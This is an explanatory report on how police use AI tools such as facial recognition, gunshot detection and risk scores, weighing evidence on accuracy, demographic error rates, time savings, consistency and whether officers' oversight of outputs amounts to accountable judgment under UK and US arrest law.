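# AI Tools in Policing and the Accountable Judgment of Officers

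## What do police use AI for, and which decisions stay with the officer?

Police use AI tools to compare, sort or summarise information. Some search for a face or a number plate. Others listen for gunfire, forecast where crime will occur, score how likely a person is to offend, or draft paperwork. A tool's output is whatever it gives the officer, such as a list of faces, an alert, a score or a draft.

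Police forces and governments generally insist that AI outputs only inform officers, who then decide. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing in England and Wales, says in its factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) that officers and trained operators always decide whether and how to use a suggested match. Critics doubt that this decision involves much judgment. Mike Neville, a former London detective who founded a police unit of "super recognisers" (officers with an exceptional memory for faces), told the New Statesman that a force can put any officer through a basic decision procedure to sign off a match. The dispute is about accountable judgment, meaning a decision that an identifiable officer makes for reasons that officer holds, can explain and must answer for. How much judgment is left to the officer depends first on the kind of output.

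### The kinds of tool

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | What an officer may do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective facial recognition | A stored image of an unknown person | A list of similar faces from a database | Compare the faces and look for other evidence |
| Live facial recognition | Video of passers-by, and a watchlist of faces | An alert that pairs a passer-by with a face on the watchlist | Compare the two images, approach the person, arrest if there are grounds |
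| Phone-based facial recognition | A photograph that an officer takes of someone during an encounter | A list of similar faces | Settle who the person is, then use whatever powers apply |
| Number-plate reader | Camera images of plates, and a list of vehicles of interest | An alert with the plate, time and place | Check the plate and the list entry, stop the vehicle |
| Gunshot detector | Sound from microphones in the street | An alert with an estimated location | Go there and look for casualties, cartridge cases and witnesses |
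| Weapon detector | Video or a scanner signal | An alert that marks a person or a bag | Look again, speak to the person, search if there are grounds |
| Crime forecast | Records of past crimes by time and place | A map of places with a higher predicted risk | Patrol there |
| Risk score | A person's police record and other details | A number or band for the chance of offending or of coming to harm | Decide whom to visit, supervise or protect first |
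| Text generator | Body-camera audio, notes or case files | A draft report or summary | Correct it and sign it |

Only some of these outputs point to a particular person. A forecast or gunshot alert gives an officer a reason to go to a street, but not to suspect anyone there. A plate alert concerns a vehicle, and the driver may have no connection to the person the police are looking for. Officers use text generators after they have acted, and the draft becomes part of the account that supervisors and courts use to judge the action.

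The three forms of facial recognition differ mainly in when the police encounter the person. In a retrospective search, they have only an image. In live recognition, a camera on a van or lamppost scans everyone who passes, and a nearby officer has moments to compare two pictures before the passer-by is gone. Phone-based recognition, officially called "operator-initiated", is for when officers are already dealing with someone who cannot or will not give a name. South Wales and Gwent Police use it. Merseyside Police put it on 125 officers' phones in a pilot, for use only after other reasonable ways of identifying a person had failed, according to Liberty Investigates' *Police expand use of facial recognition apps*.

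### One face search, from image to arrest

Retrospective searching involves the most people. Suppose that a doorbell camera has recorded a burglar whom nobody recognises. The investigator sends a still from the footage, known as the probe image, to a specially trained colleague, the operator. The operator usually searches the Police National Database, which all UK forces share. It holds more than 19 million custody images, the photographs that police take of people after arrest, and about 16 million of them are open to face searches, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025). The High Court ruled in 2012 that the police were acting unlawfully in keeping images of innocent people, but the Commissioner estimates that hundreds of thousands of these images are still in the database. A search can therefore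 return someone whom the police arrested once, years earlier, and never charged.

The software converts the face in the probe image into a template, a set of numbers that describes its features. It compares this template with those in the database and gives each comparison a similarity score. According to POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology, the score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how alike two templates are. A score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that both photographs show the same person. A high score also does not guarantee a resemblance that a person would notice. For example, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner says the software may propose a young black woman with a full head of hair as a match for an older, bald white man.

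The threshold comes next. It is the score below which the software reports nothing. In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the UK's National Physical Laboratory measured how the threshold affected the algorithm behind the national database. It ran 3,513 searches for people whose photograph was among about 180,000 reference images, and 3,914 for people whose photograph was not.

| Threshold | Person not in the database: searches that returned a wrong face | Person in the database: searches that found them |
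|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 99.8% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 99.5% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 99.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.90 | none | 91.9% |

A lower threshold catches more offenders but also flags more people who had nothing to do with the crime. At 0.70, about a third of the searches for someone who wasn't in the database showed the operator at least one innocent person's face. With no threshold, the right face ranked first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches for someone who was in the database, but every search for someone who wasn't would return a list of only innocent people.

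Everyday searches are probably harder than the test searches. The test photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, and the searchable part of the national database is nearly ninety times as large as the test collection, so it is likely to contain more lookalikes. Error rates also differed by demographic group. At a threshold of 0.80, searches for a white person who was not in the collection returned a wrong face 0.04% of the time, compared with 4.0% for Asian people, 5.5% for Black people and 9.9% for Black women. Most wrong candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person in the probe image, so the risk of becoming a mistaken suspect also differs by group.

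Investigators do not choose this threshold. According to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, the threshold for the national database went up after the laboratory found the uneven errors in 2024, and both false and successful matches fell. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, told chief constables of the change in November 2024, then lowered the threshold again later that month in response to feedback from police. Other people have therefore decided how to balance missed offenders against wrong suspects before an operator looks at a candidate list. Scores from different algorithms are also not on the same scale, so the 0.6 threshold that some forces use for live recognition may be stricter or laxer than 0.8 on the national database.

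Every face that meets the threshold can go on the candidate list, up to a maximum of 50 on the national database. The operator compares the candidates with the probe image by eye and either rejects them all or passes one to the investigator, who repeats the comparison. The list may not include the person in the probe image, so even the closest match may be someone else.

The investigator then has to find corroboration, which is evidence against the suspect that does not derive from the output, such as a fingerprint at the house, phone records that place the suspect nearby, or stolen goods in the suspect's flat. Having a second officer study the same two photographs is a useful check on carelessness, but the second officer's agreement is not corroboration because it rests on the same resemblance. The Home Office treats search results as intelligence, not evidence, and its *Summary* (2025)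 of the laboratory's work requires investigators to look for corroboration before they take any operational decision. But HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, reported in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* (November 2026) that some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a match.

Police should consider an arrest only after all this, and the officer who makes it may have seen neither the footage nor the list. With live recognition, the same sequence takes about a minute, and one officer in the street does most of it. That officer compares the images, decides whether they match, talks to the passer-by and works out whether there are grounds to go further.

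### How much the police use facial recognition

According to POST, police ran 252,798 retrospective facial recognition searches in 2024 and scanned 4.6 million faces live. The inspection of November 2026 put demand for retrospective searches at more than 300,000 requests a year. Biometric Update reports that two forces made over 25,000 requests in the year to March 2026, while several made fewer than 1,000. As of March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales used live facial recognition, and the government plans to buy 40 more camera vans.

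It is much less clear how often a search helps. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from a company that sells face-comparison software, attributes to the inspectorate the finding that 74% of searches returned at least one possible match. That figure does not measure how many candidates were the right person. Police Scotland ran 4,006 searches in 2023–24, most of them on the national database and a few on a database of child abuse images, and investigators obtained 81 matches or leads, about 2%. The Scottish figure may be unusually low, since the Commissioner found that poor-quality Scottish custody images made the searches less effective. In London, according to figures Neville obtained under freedom of information law, the Metropolitan Police put names to 10,431 images of unknown suspects in the year to March 2025. Facial recognition accounted for 2,126 of them,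 and people recognised the rest.

American agencies set many of their own rules, and some divide the work in a similar way. *Investigative Searches*, a policy of the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, allows only trained facial reviewers to run a search. Under the Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center's *Face Recognition Privacy Policy* (2022), investigators at other agencies can ask the state centre to search for them, so the person who judges the face and the person who acts on that judgment work for different organisations. The centre's staff must attach a standard statement about the result to any identification they send back.

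### Why the arrest belongs to one officer

Even when many people are involved, the suspicion that counts in the United Kingdom is the arresting officer's. The leading case is the House of Lords' *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (decided in 1996, reported in 1997). A detective constable in Northern Ireland had arrested a man under anti-terrorism law after a briefing from a superior. The police held the man for six days and 13 hours, then released him without charge, and he sued.

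The judges, then the highest court in the country, applied a two-part test. The officer must actually suspect the person, and a reasonable observer who knew what the officer had in mind at the time must also be able to see grounds for that suspicion. The barrister Paul Magrath (1996), summarising the decision in *Law Report*, wrote that a superior's instruction to arrest someone cannot by itself amount to reasonable grounds, and that the constable must have some basis for the arrest, such as an informer's report. The same test governs ordinary arrests without a warrant in England and Wales, where the officer must also have reasonable grounds to think the arrest necessary, for instance to allow a prompt investigation.

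Twelve years later, the Court of Appeal held that an arresting officer could not simply infer that his superiors must have had good grounds for their order (LCCSA, *Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis v Mohamed Raissi*, 2008). Neither case involved software, but an officer who assumes there must be good grounds for a system's output is making the same inference about a machine that the court refused to accept about a senior colleague.

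The man in *O'Hara* still lost his case. The constable had investigated nothing himself, but the arrest was lawful because the briefing had given him information on which to base a suspicion. Second-hand information is enough if the officer believes it and the belief is reasonable. An officer who hears that a trained operator has matched a suspect's face to the footage also has second-hand information. Whether that alone would justify an arrest must depend on the quality of the match and on what else the officer knows, such as that the suspect lives a hundred miles away. The rule ensures that a particular person holds the suspicion and has to defend it, but that person need not have looked for reasons to doubt it.

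In the United States, reasonable suspicion permits only a brief stop, whereas a British officer can arrest on reasonable grounds for suspicion if the arrest is necessary. Under the standard the Supreme Court set in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), a hunch is not enough for a stop, and the officer must be able to point to specific facts, and sensible inferences from them, that tie the individual to a crime. To pat the person down for weapons, the officer must also reasonably suspect that the person is armed and dangerous. An arrest under American law requires probable cause, a stronger, fact-based reason to believe that the person has committed an offence.

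American courts are also less strict about who must hold the grounds for a stop. In *United States v. Hensley* (1985), the Supreme Court let officers stop a man on the strength of another department's wanted flyer, provided that the department that issued it had reasonable suspicion. The officer who makes the stop can rely on the suspicion of a colleague who has never met the suspect. But a person must have held that suspicion, and a similarity score does not meet that requirement.

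### Discretion, and how an output can take its place

An officer who has grounds for an arrest may make one but rarely has to. This lawful freedom to choose whether and how to act is called discretion. A constable who catches a teenager with a stolen bicycle, for example, may arrest, warn, or take the child home and talk to the parents.

The American political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the classic account of this freedom in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), a book about police officers, teachers, social workers and other officials who deal with the public directly. Lipsky argued that no rulebook can foresee every situation these officials meet, so they have to interpret the rules case by case, and their choices together become the policy that people experience. They also have too many cases and too little time, so they cope by using routines and rough categories. When the police say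 that an officer decides, they are promising to preserve the officer's discretion, but a ready-made score or match from an AI tool is the kind of shortcut that an overstretched official would welcome.

Alerts from live facial recognition in London did not settle what officers did next. In 2024–25 the Metropolitan Police received 2,077 alerts, of which 2,067 were correct, but more than half of the correct alerts did not end in an arrest. There were 962 arrests. Officers' restraint may not explain all of the difference, because watchlists can also include missing people, and registered sex offenders whom officers stop only to check that they are keeping to court-imposed conditions.

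One worry is automation bias, in which people rely on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence themselves. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea in the 1990s while studying how pilots used automated cockpit aids, and researchers have since looked for it in police officers. It leads to two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is following an output that is wrong, as when an investigator accepts the top candidate on the machine's list and explains away the suspect's alibi. An error of omission is missing something because the machine did not flag it.

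Omissions are easy to overlook in policing because nothing happens to draw attention to them. An investigator whose search returns no match may conclude that the burglar has no police record, when the custody photograph was actually too blurred for the software to use. Officers beside a camera van may wait for alerts and pay less attention to the crowd. The Home Office's guide, also called *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), gives the live system an 89% chance of picking out a person on the watchlist, so roughly one in nine people on it would walk past without an alert. Requiring an officer to approve every output can catch errors of commission if the officer checks properly, but it can't catch a missed alert because there is no output to approve.

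## Do the tools make enforcement faster and more consistent?

Police forces and ministers defend these tools mainly by arguing that officers reach suspects sooner and that a machine applies the same standard to everyone. There is good evidence that the tools speed up individual cases, but very little that they save time across policing as a whole. Whether the tools are consistent depends on what has to stay the same.

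### From fourteen days to minutes

The best-known claim about speed comes from a South Wales Police study, which the Home Office cited in the October 2023 edition of its factsheet *Police use of facial recognition*. In the study, identifications took around fourteen days without retrospective facial recognition and typically minutes with it. The 2023 factsheet gives no sample size or method and does not link to the study, and the Home Office dropped the claim from the December 2025 edition.

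Most of the fourteen days was probably spent waiting. Before the force had the software, officers posted pictures of unknown suspects on its intranet and asked neighbourhood teams to look through them regularly, according to *Making it easier for South Wales Police to tackle crime*, a page by the software's supplier, NEC Software Solutions. A picture could sit there for two weeks but take each officer only a few seconds to check. The wait matters a great deal to victims, since a burglar who is still free may burgle again, but cutting it to ten minutes does not save any officer two weeks of work.

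Operators told Cardiff University researchers, who watched the force introduce the software in 2017 and 2018, that a request typically took about an hour. An operator copied the image to a USB stick, loaded it onto a separate laptop, looked through 200 suggested faces and checked police records when unsure. The work is probably quicker now because the force's current system returns no more than 50 faces. The researchers also found that the software rejected 1,044 of the 1,524 requests made between October 2017 and March 2018 (69%), without producing a list of faces, because the image was too poor. Many officers had photographed a CCTV screen with their phones. Operators confirmed a possible match in 333 cases (22%). A typical time for successful identifications does not include the requests that failed.

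When a search works, its speed can be valuable. In September 2017, detectives wanted one man for eight burglaries in three days in one part of Cardiff. An investigator sent in CCTV stills and received a possible match the same day, and officers made an arrest the next day. The burglar had left DNA on a window, but the laboratory result would have taken three or four weeks. The suspect came from Swansea, so Cardiff officers might never have recognised his face on their intranet.

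Cases like this suggest that the main benefit is identifying suspects who would otherwise remain unidentified, which the fourteen-day comparison doesn't measure. According to South Wales Police and Gwent Police's *Joint Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) and Information Security Impact Assessment* (2025), investigators should request a search only when other reasonable enquiries have failed, are not available or are unlikely to identify the person. The two forces say they would otherwise have closed some of these cases with no suspect.

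In the London figures that Neville obtained, software accounted for 2,126 of 10,431 identifications. Neville asks in the New Statesman why the force is putting money into technology instead of staff when people still do most of the identifying. The figures aren't enough to answer this, because they don't include how many images officers put through the software, how long either method took, or how many identifications were correct. The software added about a quarter to the number of identifications people made without it if nobody would otherwise have recognised the 2,126 suspects, but it mainly saved waiting if colleagues would have recognised most of them within a fortnight. Of the 17,760 images the force received that year, 7,329 (about 41%) remained unidentified by either method.

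### Six million hours

The Home Office forecasts that AI will save six million hours a year, mostly on paperwork. The forecast appeared in a January 2026 white paper on police reform. Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans* (2026) lists the tasks behind it: disclosing evidence to the defence, analysing CCTV footage, preparing case files, recording and classifying crimes, and translating or transcribing documents. The government expects to reach that annual saving by 2028–29, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Neighbourhood Policing*.

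In the Home Office speech *Policing minister on the launch of PoliceAI* (June 2026), the minister equated the saving of six million hours with 3,000 full-time officers, or 2,000 hours each (40 hours a week for 50 weeks). The minister attributed over a million of those hours to software that redacts sensitive details from recordings and documents, a figure that assumes all 43 forces use it. The government had helped 26 of them adopt it.

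The forecast was made before the trials that might support it. Up to ten forces are to pilot tools for sorting, disclosing and summarising digital evidence during 2026–27, before a national rollout in 2027, according to the NPCC's *Launch of PoliceAI, a new National Centre for AI in Policing*. The Home Office's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) reported in June 2026 that officials were still working out how to monitor and evaluate the new centre. Some estimates exist for tools already in use. In a February letter, the minister Lord Katz (2026) credited one transcription tool with saving 33,000 investigator hours, about half of one per cent of the annual target, and wrote that redaction software sometimes cuts the time needed by up to 60%.

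Van Ark and Hoskins (2026), productivity researchers at the University of Manchester, call the predicted savings "unmapped and unproven" in *How the Policing White Paper can deliver for police productivity*. They argue that technology saves time only if it speeds up the step that is delaying the rest. If a force cannot examine seized phones fast enough, for example, extra officers will make more arrests, seize more phones and lengthen the queue. Faster face searches could have a similar effect, because an investigator still has to corroborate every match. Van Ark and Hoskins also expect productivity to fall at first, while forces retrain staff and connect new systems to old ones, and warn that the white paper makes no allowance for this.

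Even when the tools save time, policing may not improve. The Home Office's *Police Use of Facial Recognition Guide* (2025) says only that the time freed "should, in theory" allow police to investigate more complicated crimes or spend longer on the beat. The inspectorate found in November 2026 that forces could not show that retrospective searches had improved their performance.

### Arrests from live facial recognition

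Live facial recognition requires a lot of officers' time up front. Daragh Murray, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London who evaluated the Metropolitan Police's early trials, told the New Statesman that a single deployment takes around 15 officers and that it is debatable whether the technology is efficient at all.

London accounts for most of the British arrests. The current edition of *Police use of facial recognition* reports that the Metropolitan Police made more than 1,300 between January 2024 and September 2025, including the 962 in the last twelve months. Other forces made perhaps a few dozen more in those twelve months, though the government has acknowledged that it keeps no central record, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* (November 2026).

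Smaller forces have made far fewer arrests per deployment. Essex Police made 11 arrests in 38 deployments. South Wales Police spent more than £3.5 million over seven years and made 93 arrests, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time*. That is roughly £38,000 per arrest, although annual spending fell from £1.1 million in the first year to about £188,000 in 2024.

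Some of the people officers find this way had avoided arrest for a long time. During a trial in Western Australia, police in a shopping centre car park arrested a woman whose warrant had been outstanding for 426 days. But an arrest total can't show whether 15 officers with a list of addresses would have found more wanted people by knocking on doors. The British government has funded a national evaluation of how facial recognition affects policing and crime, but it was still under way in December 2025.

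### The case for a fixed rule

The argument for consistency is that a fixed rule gives the same result for the same facts, whoever is on duty. Two officers who see the same car at the same speed may make different decisions, and one officer may be harsher at the end of a night shift. Some of this variation comes from prejudice, tiredness or habit, but some of it is good use of discretion, since cases that look alike on paper can differ in ways that should count.

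Officers can disagree even about the race of the person in front of them. *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race* uses state patrol records from Arizona, Colorado and Texas. Among drivers stopped more than once, officers recorded 9% as different races at different stops, most often as white at one and Hispanic at another. Officers were also more likely to record the same driver as Hispanic in a county with a larger Hispanic population.

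*The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops*, by Xu, Smart and colleagues, compares police stops in Chicago with tickets issued automatically by traffic cameras. The researchers used mobile phone location data from about 46 million trips to estimate who drives on each of the city's roads, then compared these estimates with around 650,000 police stops and over 700,000 camera tickets from 2019. On roads where half the drivers were Black, Black drivers received about 54% of the speed-camera tickets but accounted for about 70% of police stops. On roads where half the drivers were white, white drivers received just under half of the camera tickets and accounted for under 20% of the stops. These percentages come from *Black drivers in Chicago more likely to be stopped by police* (2024), published by the University of Sydney, where one of the researchers works.

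The gap is large, but it does not measure prejudice alone. A speed camera detects one offence, while officers stop drivers for many reasons, so the two groups of drivers may have behaved differently. The University of Illinois Chicago's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras* explains that the researchers took the driver's race from police reports for the stops but had to estimate it for the camera tickets. Xu and colleagues found that Black drivers were more likely to get camera tickets too.

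A disparity can also come from where police enforce a rule. *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* examines speeding stops in ten American cities. In each city, areas with 10% of the residents accounted for between 56% and 76% of the stops. A city that put its speed cameras in the same few places would issue the most fines in those neighbourhoods, even if every camera worked perfectly.

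The Chicago result is still strong evidence that an automatic rule can treat drivers more evenly than officers do, but it is weaker evidence for the AI tools in this dispute. A speed camera measures the offence itself, whereas a face search measures only a resemblance to someone who may have committed one. The cameras also replaced the officer's decision to stop a driver. When officers are free to reject a tool's output, their own inconsistency affects the outcome again.

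### What has to stay the same?

People who call a tool consistent may mean that it treats similar cases the same way, that its error rates are equal across groups, or that every force uses it the same way. A tool can be consistent in any one of these senses but not the others.

Software treats similar cases the same way only while its settings stay the same. In 2017 and 2018, South Wales Police moved the threshold for live facial recognition from 0.55 to 0.60, then to 0.57 and 0.59, as the force tried to limit wrong alerts without losing too many correct ones. At 0.55, during the Champions League final in Cardiff, the system produced 2,632 alerts, only 78 of them correct. Researchers from Cardiff University found that months later, at a rugby international, one van was apparently still using an old setting. Whether a passer-by triggered an alert could therefore depend on which van they walked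 past. Police leaders also raised and then lowered the threshold for the national database in 2024, so the same image could have produced different candidate lists a few weeks apart.

Applying the same face-matching threshold to everyone can still produce unequal error rates. When the National Physical Laboratory did this, wrong faces came up far more often in searches for Black and Asian people than in searches for white people. Police could even out the errors by setting a different threshold for each group, but they would then be treating identical scores differently. They could also raise the threshold for everyone, but would miss more offenders.

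A flaw in the national algorithm can affect every force's searches, whereas an officer who is bad at telling strangers apart makes errors only in their own cases. The Home Office could in principle correct such a flaw everywhere at once by replacing the algorithm, which is easier than retraining thousands of officers, but it has been slow to do so. The laboratory found the uneven errors in 2024, and the government plans to make a replacement available to forces in 2027. The replacement showed no significant bias in independent tests.

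Police also choose whose faces to look for, so testing the algorithm is not enough either. The ICO, the data protection regulator, wants every force to test routinely for discriminatory outcomes, including any that come from the make-up of its watchlists (*Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use*, 2026).

Uniform use across forces is a separate aim, and Britain is far from achieving it. Some forces run far more retrospective searches than others, so the chance that police will run one for a burglary depends partly on which force investigates. The Home Office argues that its new national centre will help give the public a more consistent service, but chief constables will still decide which tools to use.

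Using different suppliers gives police forces some protection, though. Essex Police bought its live system from different suppliers than the London police did, and recently paused its use after finding problems with the algorithm. If every force had used the same software, they would all have had the same problems.

### Eight wrong alerts in Western Australia

Police in Western Australia tested live facial recognition from June to October 2026. In the first three months, they scanned 905,117 faces and received 209 alerts, eight of them wrong, according to Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia*. The final totals come from the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*. The Essex figures come from Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025) and date from before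 that force paused its use of the technology.

| Deployments | Faces scanned | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Wrong, as a share of faces | Wrong, as a share of alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, first three months | 905,117 | 209 | 8 | 0.0009% | 3.8% | 79 |
| Western Australia, all five months | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% | 122 |
| Essex, October 2023 to February 2025 | 383,356 | 61 | 1 | 0.0003% | 1.6% | 11 |

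The Western Australian force publishes the share of face scans that lead to a wrong alert, which was about one in 113,000 in the first three months. That figure is useful to someone deciding whether to walk past the van. The total counts scans rather than people. The system keeps no record of anyone who doesn't trigger an alert, so a commuter who passes the van every morning adds to the total each time.

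The share of alerts that are wrong matters much more to the person an officer stops, because the system has already picked that person out. In the first three months, about one alert in 26 was wrong. The officer also needs this number to judge how far to trust an alert before asking any questions. It is only an estimate, since a few more or fewer errors would change it considerably.

The share of alerts that are wrong also depends on how many wanted people walk by. In the first three months, 201 alerts were correct. If the van had scanned as many faces in places where only a tenth as many wanted people passed, it would have produced about 20 correct alerts and still about eight wrong ones, so nearly 30% of its alerts would have been wrong. The error rate as a share of faces would still have been 0.0009%. A force that moves the van from a city centre to a quiet suburb can therefore make each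 alert much less reliable without changing the software or the error rate it publishes.

None of the nine people wrongly flagged during the trial was arrested. Police commissioner Col Blanch said that officers spoke to each of them and asked relevant questions, and that nobody complained, according to Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026). Under the force's rules, an alert alone is not grounds for arrest.

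Bill Rowlings, who runs the campaign group Civil Liberties Australia, rejects the force's error rate for a different reason. He argues that nobody will know the true rate until the 122 people arrested have been to court, and that if half of them are not convicted, it will be 50%. This confuses mistakes in identifying people with mistakes in choosing whom to put on the list. If the police arrest the right man on a warrant and a jury later acquits him, the system still identified him correctly. Convictions would help to show whether the police had put the right people on the list, which cannot be judged from the cameras' accuracy.

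## What does it mean to say that AI only supports an officer's decision?

Police forces say that an officer should always check whether an AI tool's suggestion is right before taking any serious step, as happened with the nine people wrongly flagged in Western Australia. How well this protects people depends on whether the officer tries to check and on what the officer is able to find out.

### The official case

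The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025) summarises tests of the software due to replace the current national algorithm. It states that "No decisions will be made by the algorithm." The operator and the investigator can each reject a suggested match, and two checks can let through far fewer wrong matches than one. If each person caught 80% of the wrong candidates, independently of the other, only 4% would get past both.

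With live facial recognition, an officer can talk to the passer-by as well as compare pictures. British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), written for a pilot on the railways, rules out any action based on an alert alone. Whoever receives the alert must consider how well the system is performing, the conditions at the site and their own training and experience, then decide whether to approach the person. The force says the officer keeps "full control".

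In *Written evidence (NTL0026)*, a submission to the UK Parliament, Noyes and Moreton describe the alternative, a "lights out" system that automatically accepts a match if the similarity score is high enough. Passport e-gates can work this way. Mistakes at an e-gate are usually easier to put right than a mistaken arrest, which is a good reason for the police to want a person to review a match before they act on it.

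Supporters also expect the software to correct the officer. Governments adopt algorithms partly because they hope to replace biased human decisions, as Ben Green (2022) notes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. A detective who suspects the same few local teenagers of every burglary might learn from a face search that the burglar came from another city, as the man in the Cardiff case did.

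The tools should also give officers more time. Alex Murray, who leads on AI for Britain's police chiefs, said in the NPCC's *Policing will always use Artificial Intelligence responsibly* (2024) that demand for policing always exceeds supply, and that AI frees officers to concentrate on the people who need them most. He also promised that trained officers would always make the final decisions.

This is a reasonable division of labour, in which the software and the detective should each catch mistakes the other would miss. The software can search millions of photographs, which no detective could do, and the detective can find out where the man in the photograph was on the night of the burglary.

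### What has to be true

The argument rests on five assumptions, and evidence could show any of them to be false.

| Assumption | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| The output is only a suggestion | Briefings that call a candidate "the suspect", or a rule that officers must justify rejecting an output but not accepting it |
| The officer has other information | Arrests where everything in the file derives from the output |
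| The officer can tell a good output from a bad one | Tests in which officers accept wrong outputs about as often as right ones |
| The officer has the time and freedom to reject it | Checks that become shorter, and rejections that become rarer, as the queue grows |
| The officer answers for the result | Records that don't show who checked the output or why they accepted it |

All five conditions have to hold, and the remedy depends on which one fails. Training will not help an officer who has only ten seconds for each comparison, nor will extra time help one who cannot tell two strangers apart.

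An AI tool's output can be more than a suggestion even when an officer is free to reject it. In a facial recognition search, the software discards almost every face in the database before an operator sees the candidate list, and the operator cannot choose a face that is not on it. The result can also sound more certain as it is passed on. The operator sees a possible match, the investigator receives a confirmed one, and the officer who makes the arrest may hear only a name. In *Police use of facial recognition*, the Home Office says that safeguards ensure the algorithm does not "solely influence" an investigation, but an algorithm could meet that standard and still have nearly all the influence.

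Whether the officer has other information depends on the tool. An officer with a face match can look for corroboration. An officer with a risk score may turn to the person's police record, but the software probably calculated the score from that same record. Reading the record might reveal a mistake, such as someone else's conviction, but it can't provide independent support for the score.

Risk scores are also harder to recognise as wrong. An officer can check a match by comparing two photographs, but has no similar way to check a 70% chance of reoffending. Even if the person doesn't reoffend, the score may have been right, because three in ten people with that score shouldn't. Only the results for a large group can show whether the scores are accurate, and an officer deals with one person at a time. Leaving the decision to an officer therefore protects people much less against a bad score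 than against a bad match.

As for time, the railway force's policy acknowledges that too large a watchlist may produce more alerts than the available staff can manage. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports that Green made a similar point to the Financial Times, saying that human overseers in general work to a tight schedule and have many cases to review.

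Police leaders want to use the hours that AI saves for other work. Murray wants officers back out in their communities. Andy Marsh, who heads the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, wants more time for front-line work (College of Policing, 2025). Both are sensible uses of the time, but if a force assigns every saved hour to patrol, it leaves none for checking matches, which is supposed to make the tool safe.

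The official guidance also allows different ideas of what the human does. In its general guidance on data-driven technology, the College of Policing defines human-in-the-loop as combining human and machine intelligence "to inform decision making". An officer who glanced at an output and approved it could satisfy that definition. The College's *Deciding when to use AI* (2025) sets a higher standard, requiring the person to make the decision while aware of the tool's risks and limitations.

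Responsibility is clearest for chief officers, who decide whether and how their force uses AI. The Home Office says it should be clear who is accountable both for a tool's performance and for what police personnel do with its output. The College asks forces to name the individuals who authorise a tool, but to record only the role of the human in the loop. Forces also need to record which officer made each decision and why, because a role alone doesn't show who accepted a match or what their reasons were. The railway force at least requires staff to log each decision about an alert in the software.

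### When the human is there for show

Green studied 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found them flawed. Evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight the policies expect. The policies therefore give governments a false sense of security, which makes it easier to adopt tools that are faulty or that the public has good reason to oppose. Agencies and suppliers can then avoid responsibility for the harm, which may leave the last officer in the chain to take the blame.

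The response to the uneven errors in Britain's national face-matching software shows how this can happen. The Home Office and the police kept the software in use. They pointed out that two people had to look at every possible match, and reissued the guidance on those checks. The Home Office said the police were confident that their training and practices protected the public from the bias. The Home Secretary then asked the inspectorate to assess how well those protections worked, and the inspectors found investigators who did not know they had to corroborate a match.

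The threshold change and the planned replacement algorithm were also part of the response. But until the replacement arrives, much of the case for continuing to use the software rests on a safeguard that the government had not evaluated when it expressed its confidence. Green would instead require an agency to show that its form of oversight works, and to submit the evidence to public review, before relying on that oversight.

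Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) ask in *Strange Loops* whether it matters if a person only seems to be in control. They distinguish between having real influence over a particular case and appearing to have it. They use the term "skeuomorphic humanity" for arrangements in which a human appears to have influence but doesn't. A skeuomorph is a feature that survives as decoration after losing its function, like the shutter click on a phone camera.

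Brennan-Marquez and colleagues give the example of a clerk at a vehicle licensing office who rejects a digital insurance card because the rules require paper. The driver argues, thinking the clerk might be persuaded, but the clerk has no power to make an exception. They identify two harms. The driver wastes effort on an appeal that cannot succeed, and the public never gets to debate whether it wants a machine to make these decisions, because it thinks a person already does.

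Unlike the clerk, a police officer who doubts a match can refuse to make the arrest, and British law requires the officer to have reasonable suspicion. So the strict version of this criticism, in which the human has no influence at all, does not fit the official procedure, but it does fit a force whose officers never use their power to refuse. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, calls such arrangements quasi-automation and proposes seven criteria for telling meaningful human involvement from rubber-stamping, a distinction that European data protection guidance also draws.

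People can sometimes oversee an algorithm effectively. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a study of child welfare staff who used a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. The staff could consider other information and override the tool, and they did catch bad scores. But they had experience of making these decisions without a score, and a detective who has only ever worked with candidate lists may not have that advantage. Although the study did not involve police, it is good evidence that effective oversight depends on who does the checking and how much freedom they have.

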